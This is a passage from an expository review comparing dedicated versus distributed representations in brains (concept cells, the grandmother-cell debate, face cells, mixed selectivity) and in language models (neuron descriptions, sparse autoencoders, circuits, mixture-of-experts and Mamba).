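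Tasks that share components may not need separate units or directions. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three tasks built from shared components (*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*). They found that the same subspaces of neural activity carried the relevant information in different tasks. Such a code is organized by the tasks' components, so a search for units specific to each task would miss its structure.

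### Learning in sequence

Tasks that arrive one after another create a further reason to separate units. When a network learns something new, it can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic interference. Suppose an old item A and a new item B produce hidden activations $h_A$ and $h_B$. If the network's error on B is $e_B$, one step of training on the outgoing weights changes the output for A by an amount proportional to

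$$e_B\,(h_B \cdot h_A)$$

If the two items share no active units, the dot product is zero and the output for A stays the same. In a layer of 100 on-off units, two random patterns that each have 50 active units share 25 of them on average. If each pattern has only 10 active units, they share one on average, and about a third of pairs share none. A sparse code can therefore prevent most interference without giving each item its own unit.

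Mixed patterns such as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ can also have a dot product of zero, but training changes the incoming weights as well. If a ReLU unit is inactive for the new item, its activation and slope are both zero, so training on that item changes none of its weights. Separate units therefore protect an old item better than separate directions do, but not completely, because units that learn the new item may also start responding to the old one.

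In 1971, David Marr proposed that the hippocampus uses sparse codes to store new memories quickly, and later theorists added that this protects older knowledge elsewhere in the brain. In 1992, Robert French applied a similar idea to an artificial network. His training method strengthened the most active hidden units for each input and weakened the rest, so that different inputs shared fewer units. French called the resulting codes semi-distributed, because each input still used several units, and found that they reduced forgetting.

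Learning tasks in sequence doesn't always separate units, however. *Harnessing behavioral diversity to understand circuits for cognition* (2019) notes that units became more mixed when Yang and colleagues trained their networks on one task after another. The training method limited changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. This protected the old tasks, so there was less pressure to keep the tasks in separate units.

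Which code is better for later learning also depends on what the network has to learn next. Johnston and Fusi found that networks with separated representations learned a new context faster if it was related to earlier ones, while less structured networks learned unrelated contexts faster.

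## Selective neurons in brains

Neuroscientists found neurons for high-level concepts long before anyone looked for such units in artificial networks. In 1969, Charles Gross and colleagues described a neuron that responded selectively to images of hands. It was in a macaque's inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects. Bowers and colleagues recount that Gross was at first nervous about calling it a "hand cell", and that he suspected other researchers ignored the work for a decade because they did not believe it. In the same year, 1969, Jerry Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" for a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Researchers still disagree about whether brains contain such neurons.

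### Concept cells

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, used such electrodes to record from eight patients as they looked at pictures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. The researchers recorded 343 single neurons and 650 "multi-units", which are signals from small groups of neurons that they could not separate.

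In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. If a picture triggered a response, a later session included three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing. The later sessions had about 89 pictures on average, each shown six times for one second. Of the 993 neurons and multi-units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and they typically responded to only about 3% of the pictures. Fifty-one responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object, although eight of these did so for two people or things.

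The best-known neuron, in one patient's left hippocampus, responded to all seven pictures showing the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. It fired about five times shortly after each one appeared and was otherwise almost silent. Each of the seven produced a stronger response than any of the other 80 pictures, so this neuron passes the strict test that every AlexNet unit measured by Gale and colleagues failed. However, the test is far easier to pass with 87 pictures than with 721,536 photographs.

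The neuron did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, although a detector for Aniston should have. Quian Quiroga later reported that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. The neuron was therefore not strictly dedicated to Aniston, although most viewers closely associate the two actresses.

A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. It did not respond to other people dressed as Catwoman. These images share no simple visual feature. Only eight of the 132 units responded selectively to both a person or thing and its written name. One multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient believed that both buildings were the opera house, so the multi-unit's activity matched what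 the patient thought the pictures showed.

In *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, Quian Quiroga calls these neurons concept cells because they are very specific and respond to the same concept in many forms.

### How many things a concept cell responds to

It is very unlikely that every neuron responds to just one thing, because the researchers found too many responsive neurons. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 different things. If each neuron responded to only one of 10,000 things, the researchers would find about $42 \times 88 / 10{,}000 \approx 0.37$ responsive neurons in a session with 42 recorded neurons and 88 pictures. They actually found about eight on average.

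Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this into an estimate. Let $a$ be the probability that a neuron responds to a randomly chosen thing. If every value of $a$ is equally likely beforehand, and the neuron responds to $r$ of $S$ pictures, the probability density for $a$ becomes

$$(S+1)\binom{S}{r}\,a^r(1-a)^{S-r}$$

For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value of $a$ is 1%, which would mean it responds to 100 things out of 10,000. A value of one in 10,000 is possible but much less likely. A neuron that responds to none of the pictures suggests a smaller $a$, so Waydo and colleagues extended the method to combine all the neurons in a session, including those that didn't respond.

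Across 34 sessions with 1,425 neurons and multi-units, the average estimate of $a$ was 0.54%. For a person who knows 10,000 to 30,000 things, this means each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, so a typical picture activates about five million of them.

The estimate assumes that all neurons have the same $a$. If they did, an average session would have had about 16 responsive neurons, which together responded to 18 pictures. The observed average was about eight neurons, which together responded to 16 pictures. Waydo and colleagues considered the overall fit very good, but the shortfall in responsive neurons suggests that some neurons respond to many more things than others.

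Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, allowed for this by fitting two populations to the 2005 data. They found that fewer than 5% of the neurons belonged to a distributed code and that the rest responded far more rarely. Electrodes also miss silent neurons, which may be 30 times as numerous as the detected ones. After accounting for them, Collins and Jin calculated that the rarely responding neurons could cover 100,000 or more categories, with each neuron responding to only one.

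They don't think the whole brain could work this way, because there are far too many possible inputs for each to have its own neuron. Grandmother cells would therefore need a distributed code as their input. Their analysis shows that the recordings do not rule out grandmother cells, but it relies heavily on neurons with no observed response. A silent neuron might respond only to one concept that the experiment didn't present, or it might do something else.

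Waydo and colleagues also treat their figure as an upper bound, because they missed silent neurons and showed patients familiar things, which may trigger more responses than unfamiliar ones. If we add 30 silent neurons for every recorded one, the average falls to between two and five things per neuron. But we would learn little about the Aniston neuron from that average, because it is not silent. Waydo and colleagues also mention that these neurons may instead signal how familiar or recent something is. Each might then respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things that the memory system is tracking.

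### The grandmother-cell debate

In 2009, Bowers argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* that single-neuron recordings support localist models. On this view, a grandmother cell represents one familiar person, word or object, though it may respond weakly to similar ones. Researchers have recorded many neurons that seem to fit this description. According to Bowers, these recordings count against distributed models, because those models predict that each neuron helps to represent many unrelated things.

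Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), disputed every step of Bowers's argument. Bowers had written that the important question is whether a neuron "codes for" more than one thing, rather than whether it responds to more than one. Plaut and McClelland replied that this changes the subject from activity to knowledge, which a network stores in its connections. For example, if the unit for the word "time" is removed from a classic model of reading, the model no longer recognises "time" as a word, even though its letter units respond as before. Recordings measure only activity, so they can't show that a neuron is dedicated to one thing in this sense.

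Plaut and McClelland also doubted that the neurons were as selective as they looked. In one study of monkeys, one of 850 neurons responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. It might have responded to more faces if the researchers had shown more. Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 things in the estimate by Waydo and colleagues could all be images of one person. Plaut and McClelland replied that $a$ is the share of distinct things a neuron responds to. If a neuron responded to only one thing and $a$ were 0.2%, the person would know only 500 things.

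They also think Bowers was wrong about what distributed models predict. In their approach, training determines how many units are active and how similar the things that activate each one are. They expect regular tasks to produce denser activity and arbitrary tasks, such as recognising faces, to produce sparser activity. This removes the conflict with the recordings, but it also means that selective neurons provide little evidence for or against distributed models in general.

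Their last objection was that nobody can say what counts as "one thing". They imagined a piece of toast that Bowers ate one morning. Bowers had never seen that piece, so recognising it must have depended on experience with other toast. A single unit for all toast would ignore differences that sometimes matter, such as the kind of bread, and adding a unit for each kind would still miss finer differences. If each remembered piece had its own unit and recognition drew on all of them, the knowledge would be distributed across those units.

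Bowers answered in 2010 that the theory covers only familiar things that a person can identify. He quotes this reply in a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. The reply uses another of Plaut and McClelland's examples, a tulip on McClelland's table. Bowers argues that McClelland needs a unit for that tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and other neurons active at the same time supply the details. This is a reasonable answer about objects that people see only once. But Bowers also concedes that perceiving a particular tulip depends on a pattern over many neurons, which narrows the disagreement to how people identify what they already know.

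*Measuring sparseness in the brain* (Quian Quiroga and Kreiman, 2010) argues that distributed, localist and grandmother-cell codes lie on a continuum, and that measuring how sparse a code is makes more sense than assigning it one of these labels. It also argues that sparseness differs between regions, with distributed codes in primary sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones in higher areas. A measure of sparseness is useful, but it does not show whether the things that activate a neuron have anything in common. A neuron that responds to Aniston and Kudrow may have the same sparseness as one that responds to Aniston and spiders, but it is much easier to interpret.

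Concept cells respond selectively, but nobody has shown that the brain depends on individual cells or that the same information is missing elsewhere. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, argue that such cells may exist but have no causal effect, and note that no patient is known to have lost the ability to recognise just one face. That is weak evidence against localist codes in general, because no ordinary injury would destroy all the copies of a cell and nothing else. A stronger reason for doubt, which Quian Quiroga and colleagues acknowledge, is that people who have lost parts of both medial temporal lobes can generally still perceive images normally, so concept cells are more likely to help with storing memories than with recognising what is in a picture.

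### Context and word meaning

Newer recordings from patients have tested whether concept cells respond differently in different contexts. They might, because a place cell in a rat's hippocampus, which fires when the animal is in a particular spot, can fire in a completely different spot in a very similar room. In 2025, Hernan Rey and colleagues told patients two different stories about the same person or place. About 97% of the neurons that responded to the person or place did so equally in both stories, and almost no neuron responded only to a particular person in a particular story. In 2026, Marcel Bausch and colleagues studied patients who compared pictures after reading different questions, and found that the neurons carrying information about the picture were mostly separate from those carrying information about the question.

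The brain seems to represent ordinary words differently, using many neurons for each. In 2025, Melissa Franch and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in the hippocampus while patients listened to stories. Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, and words with similar meanings in context tended to produce similar patterns of activity across many neurons. This held when the researchers measured similarity with a language model that takes the surrounding text into account, but not with one that gives each word a single fixed vector.

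Although the two sets of results come from the same part of the brain, they conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to 50 to 150 of many thousands of things will look dedicated to one thing when a patient sees only 14 people and objects, but polysemantic when the patient hears thousands of words. The difference in context effects also makes sense, because Aniston is the same person in every story, whereas the meaning of "bank" depends on context. The most direct check would be to record the same neurons in both kinds of test, which no one has yet done.

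### Mixed selectivity

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in flexible behaviour, respond to combinations of several variables, a property called mixed selectivity. This can help later neurons read out information if the variables combine nonlinearly.

Suppose one neuron signals the context $c$ and another signals a stimulus $s$, and each is either −1 or 1. An animal has to respond when the two match. A weighted sum of $c$ and $s$ can't detect matches, because its values for the two matching cases always add up to zero, and so do its values for the two others. No threshold can put both matches on one side and both mismatches on the other. Linear mixtures such as $c+s$ and $c-s$ don't help, but a neuron that computes $m = \text{ReLU}(c+s-1)$ does:

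| $c$ | $s$ | $m$ | $4m - c - s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

A threshold of 1 on the last column detects matches. There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to these four cases. A weighted sum and a threshold can produce 14 of them from the two pure neurons, and all 16 when the mixed neuron is added. The gap between possible and producible assignments grows quickly with the number of variables. Four pure neurons allow only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible assignments.

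*The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, by Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, describes this advantage as well accepted: nonlinear mixing produces a high-dimensional representation that simple linear classifiers can read in many ways. This is an argument against a code made up only of neurons that each represent one variable, but not against every localist code, since four neurons dedicated to the four combinations would also allow all 16 assignments.

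In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues found evidence that monkeys use such a code. The monkeys had to remember two pictures in order and then either recognise or reproduce the sequence. Prefrontal neurons often responded to a combination of picture and task differently from the sum of their responses to each, and together they allowed nearly as many different yes-or-no readouts as possible. When the monkeys made mistakes, this number fell, although the activity still contained information about which pictures they had seen. This suggests the nonlinear mixing matters for behaviour, but the recordings can't rule out that something else, such as a lapse of attention, caused both the mistakes and the drop.

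### Face cells that measure features

The inferotemporal cortex, where Gross found the hand cell, also has patches of neurons that respond mainly to faces. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported that each of these face cells measures a position along one axis of variation between faces. If $\mathbf{f}$ is a list of a face's features and $\mathbf{c}$ is the cell's preferred axis, the response is approximately

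$$r = \mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{f}$$

A cell with the axis (1, 0.5) gives a response of 2 to faces with the features (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 4), so its response alone can't distinguish them. A second cell with a different axis responds differently to each. Chang and Tsao used 50 features, and about 200 cells were enough to identify a face. They found no cells that responded to just one person, and concluded that single face cells don't encode individuals.

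Bowers objects that the human faces in the experiment were unfamiliar to the monkeys, and that no theory predicts grandmother cells for strangers. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* (2019), Bowers, Martin and Gale extend this criticism to the main evidence against grandmother cells in general. The objection is fair, and a better test uses faces the animals know. Liang She and colleagues, including Tsao, ran such a test in 2024 and found that familiar faces were encoded along different axes from unfamiliar ones a short time after the faces appeared. This is still a population code, so it counts against grandmother cells in these patches more directly than the 2017 study did.

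A face cell's axis can change within a fraction of a second. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They described the images with 60 AlexNet features and calculated each cell's axis in 20-millisecond windows. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's axis was roughly the same as its axis for objects, and it separated faces from everything else. Soon afterwards, 62% of the cells in one patch reversed their direction along the two main features, and the cells also began to respond to finer details that distinguish one face from another. The switch took less than 20 milliseconds and didn't happen for objects.

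A strong response from such a cell can therefore mean "this looks like a face" at 80 milliseconds and nearly the opposite at 130 milliseconds. Many studies average over the whole response, which would mix the two codes. Units in Martin's recurrent networks often changed in a similar way over the course of a list.

The face patches and the concept cells may be two stages of one process. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) point out that the inferotemporal cortex projects directly to the medial temporal lobe. The graded responses of the inferotemporal cortex could provide the distributed input that Collins and Jin say grandmother cells would need.

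### A survey of mouse cortex

Most studies of selectivity look at one or two regions, so it is hard to know how typical their findings are. Posani, Wang and colleagues (*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, 2024) analysed about 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice had to turn a wheel to move a picture to the centre of a screen. For each neuron, the researchers estimated how strongly it responded to eight variables, including the side the picture appeared on, the mouse's choice, the reward and the speed of the wheel.

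They then asked whether the neurons in a region fall into groups with similar profiles, which they call a categorical code. To check that any groups were real, they compared them with the groups that the same algorithm found in random data with the same averages and correlations. Only a few regions, all primary sensory areas, passed this test. Elsewhere, the neurons' profiles varied without clear groups. In every region, a linear readout could perform more than 90% of the possible yes-or-no classifications tested.

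A code can be categorical without being localist, because all the neurons in a group could respond to the same mixture of variables. But if each neuron were dedicated to one of the eight variables, the groups would be easy to find, so the survey is good evidence that such neurons do not dominate most of the mouse cortex. It is weaker evidence about neurons for particular objects or places, because the task was not designed to reveal them and the survey did not include the hippocampus. The eight variables also explained only about 16% of the variation in a typical neuron's activity, so some neurons may have been dedicated to things that nobody measured.

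### Shared axes in brains and networks

A brain region could have a privileged basis even without dedicated neurons. In 2024, Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues tested for one by comparing people's brains with each other and with convolutional networks. If only the overall geometry of a representation mattered, each brain could have its own arbitrary rotation of it, and a response profile in one brain would have no particular match in another. They found that response profiles matched across brains better than they would under arbitrary rotations, for both vision and hearing. Networks trained on natural images or sounds also shared some of these axes with the brain.

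This agrees with the rotation tests on artificial networks, in which single units were easier to interpret than mixtures of units. However, the brain data came from functional MRI, which measures the combined activity of many thousands of neurons in each small volume of tissue. Shared axes at this scale could reflect how the brain groups similar neurons, even if no single neuron is dedicated to a concept.

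### Testing the causes of selectivity in brains

Brain recordings can test some of the explanations for dedicated units, though less cleanly than experiments on artificial networks. Brain region is the easiest factor to vary. According to earlier work cited by Waydo and colleagues, an average neuron in part of the monkey temporal cortex responds to about a third of the stimuli. In the human medial temporal lobe, the figure is about 0.5%. The species, stimuli and measures also differ, but they probably don't fully account for a sixtyfold difference. The cause is less clear, because the regions also differ in their inputs, their wiring and how fast they learn.

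Memory is a plausible reason for brains to have selective neurons. Many concept cells are in the hippocampus, as Marr's theory of sparse memory codes would predict. The evidence is less favourable to Bowers and colleagues' idea that selective neurons in the cortex help the brain hold several items at once. The monkeys that remembered lists of locations used overlapping groups of neurons, with a separate subspace for each position in the list.

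Energy use is another candidate, because firing uses energy and firing rates can't be negative, as the theory of Whittington and colleagues requires. If the brain learned to save energy through sparser activity, its activity should become sparser as an animal gains experience. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, compared ferrets of different ages as they watched films and found that activity in the primary visual cortex became less sparse with visual experience. This counts against a simple version of the energy account, at least in that region.

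*Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* reports that measures of sparseness can be high because a population of neurons responds in similar ways to different stimuli, even if no neuron is selective. The study found signs of this from the primary visual cortex to the frontal cortex, so some earlier reports of sparse coding may need re-examining.

Experimenters could also change the structure of an animal's task, for example by removing the extreme combinations of two variables to see whether neurons begin to mix the variables, as Dorrell and colleagues' theory predicts. But they can't retrain the same brain with a different objective, twice as many neurons or smaller initial connections, and nobody knows exactly what objective a brain's learning follows. Evidence about the loss function, weight decay, the optimiser and layer width therefore has to come from artificial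 networks.

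## Single neurons in transformer language models

Researchers can record the activation of every neuron in a language model on as much text as they like. Some have used these recordings to describe each neuron. Others think neurons are the wrong thing to describe and look for directions in the model's activation space instead.

### Describing every neuron

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in another language model. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then used only this description to guess the neuron's activation at each word in other passages. The description's score is 1 if these guesses match the real activations perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

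OpenAI's study covered all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. It reports that only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly, with an average of 0.15. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then checked the descriptions to which GPT-4 gave the highest confidence. Many of the neurons described were active on text that did not fit the description or inactive on text that did, and changing their activations had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept.

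Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the method and applied it to all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for about five cents per neuron. Activations in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so each neuron got a description for each sign. One neuron, for example, was positive for the east coast of the United States and negative for the Pacific Northwest. For each description, the system generated 25 candidates and kept the best-scoring one. Candidates for the same neuron could score very differently. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

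On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions did slightly better than those of a human expert who could revise them to raise the score:

| Model that guessed the activations | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Not trained for the task | 0.38 | 0.34 |

These scores are correlations, so the guesses account for the square of the score as a share of the variation, which is 37% for a score of 0.61 and 14% for 0.38. The trained model may simply be better at the task, but Choi and colleagues warn that it could also have learned links between descriptions and activations that a human reader would not see.

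The scores also depend heavily on the test passages. For each neuron, 20 of the 25 passages were the ones that activated it most in a held-out set of text, so the scores have the same weakness as top-activating examples. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to "stop" only after "don't". The description "the word stop" is too broad but would score well, because the passages contain few uses of "stop" without "don't" before it.

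A high score doesn't show that a neuron has a single meaning, either. Suppose a neuron is fully active for 10% of the words in the test passages, half of them about boats and half about tax, and inactive for the rest. A description that mentions only boats would score 0.69, which is above the average for Llama. A description that mentions both would score 1, although the neuron is polysemantic. Choi and colleagues found neurons described as biblical that were also active on text with no connection to the Bible. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts a neuron's strongest responses into separate meanings and describes each one. Its descriptions predict activations better than those of methods that write a single description in one step, but the neurons are still polysemantic.

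### Sparse autoencoders

Low scores might mean that concepts lie along directions that no single neuron matches. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions that were easy to describe. These directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. Some of this gap was inevitable because the search selected for high scores.

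A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without using descriptions. It is a second network, trained to turn a layer's activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$ with few active entries, and then to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. TopK allows only $k$ active entries, as in the TopK language models. Some versions use an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

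In the mixed code from earlier, the two units have activations $p+q$ and $p-q$. If only one of the two concepts is present at a time, an autoencoder that copied these units would need two active entries for every input. With the entries $\tfrac12(u_1+u_2) = p$ and $\tfrac12(u_1-u_2) = q$, it needs only one, so a limit of one active entry pushes training towards directions that match the concepts. Each entry, or SAE feature, then works like a dedicated unit in a layer that researchers have added from outside. The number of entries can be very large. Solinsky and Pakhomov used 32 for every dimension of the model, and they describe an autoencoder with 34 million entries that researchers at Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. One of that autoencoder's entries was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge.

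*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoder features are much easier to interpret than neurons. This held even when the comparison included only the most active neurons, so sparsity alone does not explain the advantage.

Fereidouni and colleagues found that SAE features still overlap. For each of the four parts of speech in a dataset, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. In Gemma-2-2B itself, about 38% of the listed units appeared on all four lists. The figure was about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 entries, and lower still in one with 65,000. Some of this overlap may be harmless. A feature that responded only to sport, for example, would respond to both nouns and verbs, so it would count as shared between parts of speech.

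Their separability score, which compares a unit's full distributions of activations across concepts, was also higher for the SAEs. On the dataset with 14 classes, it was 0.41 for the model and 0.62 and 0.68 for the two SAEs. But a special rule gives a score of 1 to any unit active for only one concept, and SAE features are more likely to benefit from it because they are inactive most of the time. Some may have scored 1 only because they were active just once or twice in the dataset.

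The same study tried to remove one concept while sparing the others. SAE features were more precise than the model's own dimensions in 38 of 40 comparisons when the study weakened each unit only at activation levels typical of the concept. When it silenced the units completely, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40, about what chance would produce. The "neurons" it tested were dimensions of the model's hidden state rather than MLP units. MLP units would have been a stronger baseline, because no activation function acts directly on the hidden-state dimensions.

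### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues made the comparison with MLP units, using circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, with sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activations. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb form, the circuit's faithfulness is

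$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every unit is fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the score down to 0.

About 200 MLP neurons, roughly 0.04% of those in the model, came close to perfect on both tests. It took about as many SAE features to get the same result. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, and Arora and colleagues identify two reasons. First, those studies used the MLP layer's outputs to the residual stream instead of the activations of its neurons. Circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times as large, as one would expect if only the activations have a privileged basis. Second, the usual way of estimating a unit's effect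 was noisy, and a better one closed the remaining gap. Neurons also avoid a limitation of SAEs, which never reconstruct the activations perfectly and so leave part of the model's computation unexplained.

They also traced how the model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing any other group except "state" also altered the top answer. Changing just one neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

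A circuit can be compact even if its neurons aren't monosemantic. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and cooking terms can still work in the agreement circuit, because the test sentences contain no cooking terms. Also, the 23 neurons in the Texas circuit were chosen because their descriptions made sense. The results show that a researcher with a specific question can often answer it with a short list of neurons. Starting from an active neuron and working out what it means is harder, since any of the things it responds to could have activated it.

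### Grammatical number

Solinsky and Pakhomov studied the same grammatical task with SAEs, mainly in the small model Pythia-70M. They found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects of the main clause, and for producing a plural verb. After "the men in the park", removing these features from the subject made the model continue with a singular verb. Adding them to a singular subject made it continue with a plural verb. The corresponding singular features had much less influence. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

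The researchers conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of that mark. If so, a search for a dedicated singular unit could fail even though the model handles singular subjects correctly. By contrast, the recurrent language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied had one unit for singular subjects and another for plural ones.

Pythia-70M also had more features that were active on plural nouns than features that affected the verb. A feature can therefore reliably indicate the plural without affecting agreement, just as some selective units can be removed without damaging the network.

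### Splitting a neuron

Another approach keeps the network's own units but splits the polysemantic ones. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) starts from the inputs that activate a unit most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to its sum. If a unit responds to both dogs and violins, pictures of each should activate it through different connections. The method groups the inputs by these contributions and creates one subunit for each group.

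Suppose the unit has a weight of 2 from a unit for fur, 2 from a unit for strings and 1 from a unit for brown surfaces. The method gives the fur connection to one subunit and the strings connection to the other, and shares the third equally:

| | Fur | Strings | Brown | Sum for a brown dog | Sum for a brown violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Subunit 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
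| Subunit 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The subunits add up to the original sum, so the network's output stays exactly the same, unlike with an SAE. Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits are about as monosemantic as those from the best existing methods, or more so.

However, any division of the weights would add up correctly, so the exact match is not evidence that the subunits correspond to real concepts. The method also relies on different concepts arriving through different units, which is less likely if the previous layer is highly polysemantic. Later layers still receive only the total, so the split explains why a unit is active but gives the network no new way to distinguish dogs from violins. The tests used a model that handles both images and text, and image models such as DINOv2. The arithmetic would also work for a text-only language model, but the quality of the subunits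 there is an open question.

### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary, or dense, transformer runs all its MLP units on every token (a word or word fragment). A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Two concepts that always go to different experts cannot interfere with each other, so one might expect these models to need less superposition.

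*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this in a version of the toy model of superposition with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. It compared a dense network with networks that divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts represented fewer features per dimension. The dense network had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Part of the reduction in superposition came from the networks leaving features out, as also happened with strong weight decay.

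Each of the three networks had 20% to 25% of its experts active, so this comparison shows the effect of having more experts, not of sparser routing. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap less, whether or not they line up with units. The two meanings coincide only in the network with 20 experts, where each expert has one hidden dimension. In another experiment, with ten experts of ten dimensions each, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature free of superposition.

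In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked at single units in 12 real language models. They trained probes to recognise 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, using one to 64 neurons at a time. Probes did better on mixture-of-experts models than on dense ones, and the gap was widest when they used only one neuron. They did better on OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about a billion parameters per token, than on the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Sparser routing also seemed to help. Probes did worse on Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, than on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%.

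The method favors mixture-of-experts models. Herbst and colleagues used the best layer of each dense model but the best expert from any layer of each mixture-of-experts model. A model with 16 layers of 64 experts offers 1,024 candidates, so its best result will be higher partly by chance. The probes for each expert also used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. If the router sends a fifth of all closing brackets to one expert, a neuron there could score perfectly and still miss the other four-fifths.

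The filtering can also distort the measure they used, the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. The samples contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples before filtering, but a specialised expert may receive mostly one kind. If a share $s$ of the remaining examples is positive, a probe that always answers "yes" scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

That is 0.67 for a balanced sample but 0.97 when 95% of the examples are positive. Sparser routing probably makes samples more imbalanced, so it could raise the scores without changing the neurons. Mixtral and Qwen3 also differ in many ways besides routing. A cleaner test would be to train one architecture on the same data with different numbers of active experts, and count a neuron as silent whenever its expert does not run.

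The study also generated automatic descriptions of whole experts. Descriptions of hundreds of experts mostly scored above 0.8 when another model used them to distinguish passages on which the expert was active from other passages. One expert closed brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another responded to the administrative geography of Iran. To test the descriptions, the researchers had a language model write new sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE, then checked the sentences by hand. In most cases, the matching expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive 80% of the time, but OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts on each token, so a random expert would be inactive 87.5% of the time. Only the results on matching sentences therefore show that descriptions can predict where the router will send a token.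 An expert with a clear function may still contain neurons with several meanings.

### State-space models

Mamba, the best-known state-space language model, stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state that it updates at every token, whereas a transformer can attend to all earlier tokens. Because Mamba has less room to store this information, one might expect it to combine more concepts.

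*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) found that a single feature in Mamba responded to parts of web addresses, times of day and hyphens, while the transformer Pythia had separate features for them. The paper suggests that Mamba saves capacity by merging minor formatting details and keeps more important concepts separate. The evidence is one pair of SAE features, which depend on how the autoencoders were trained as well as on the models. *Towards Universality* (2024) also used SAEs to compare Pythia with Mamba, on the grounds that polysemantic neurons make it hard to analyze models neuron by neuron.

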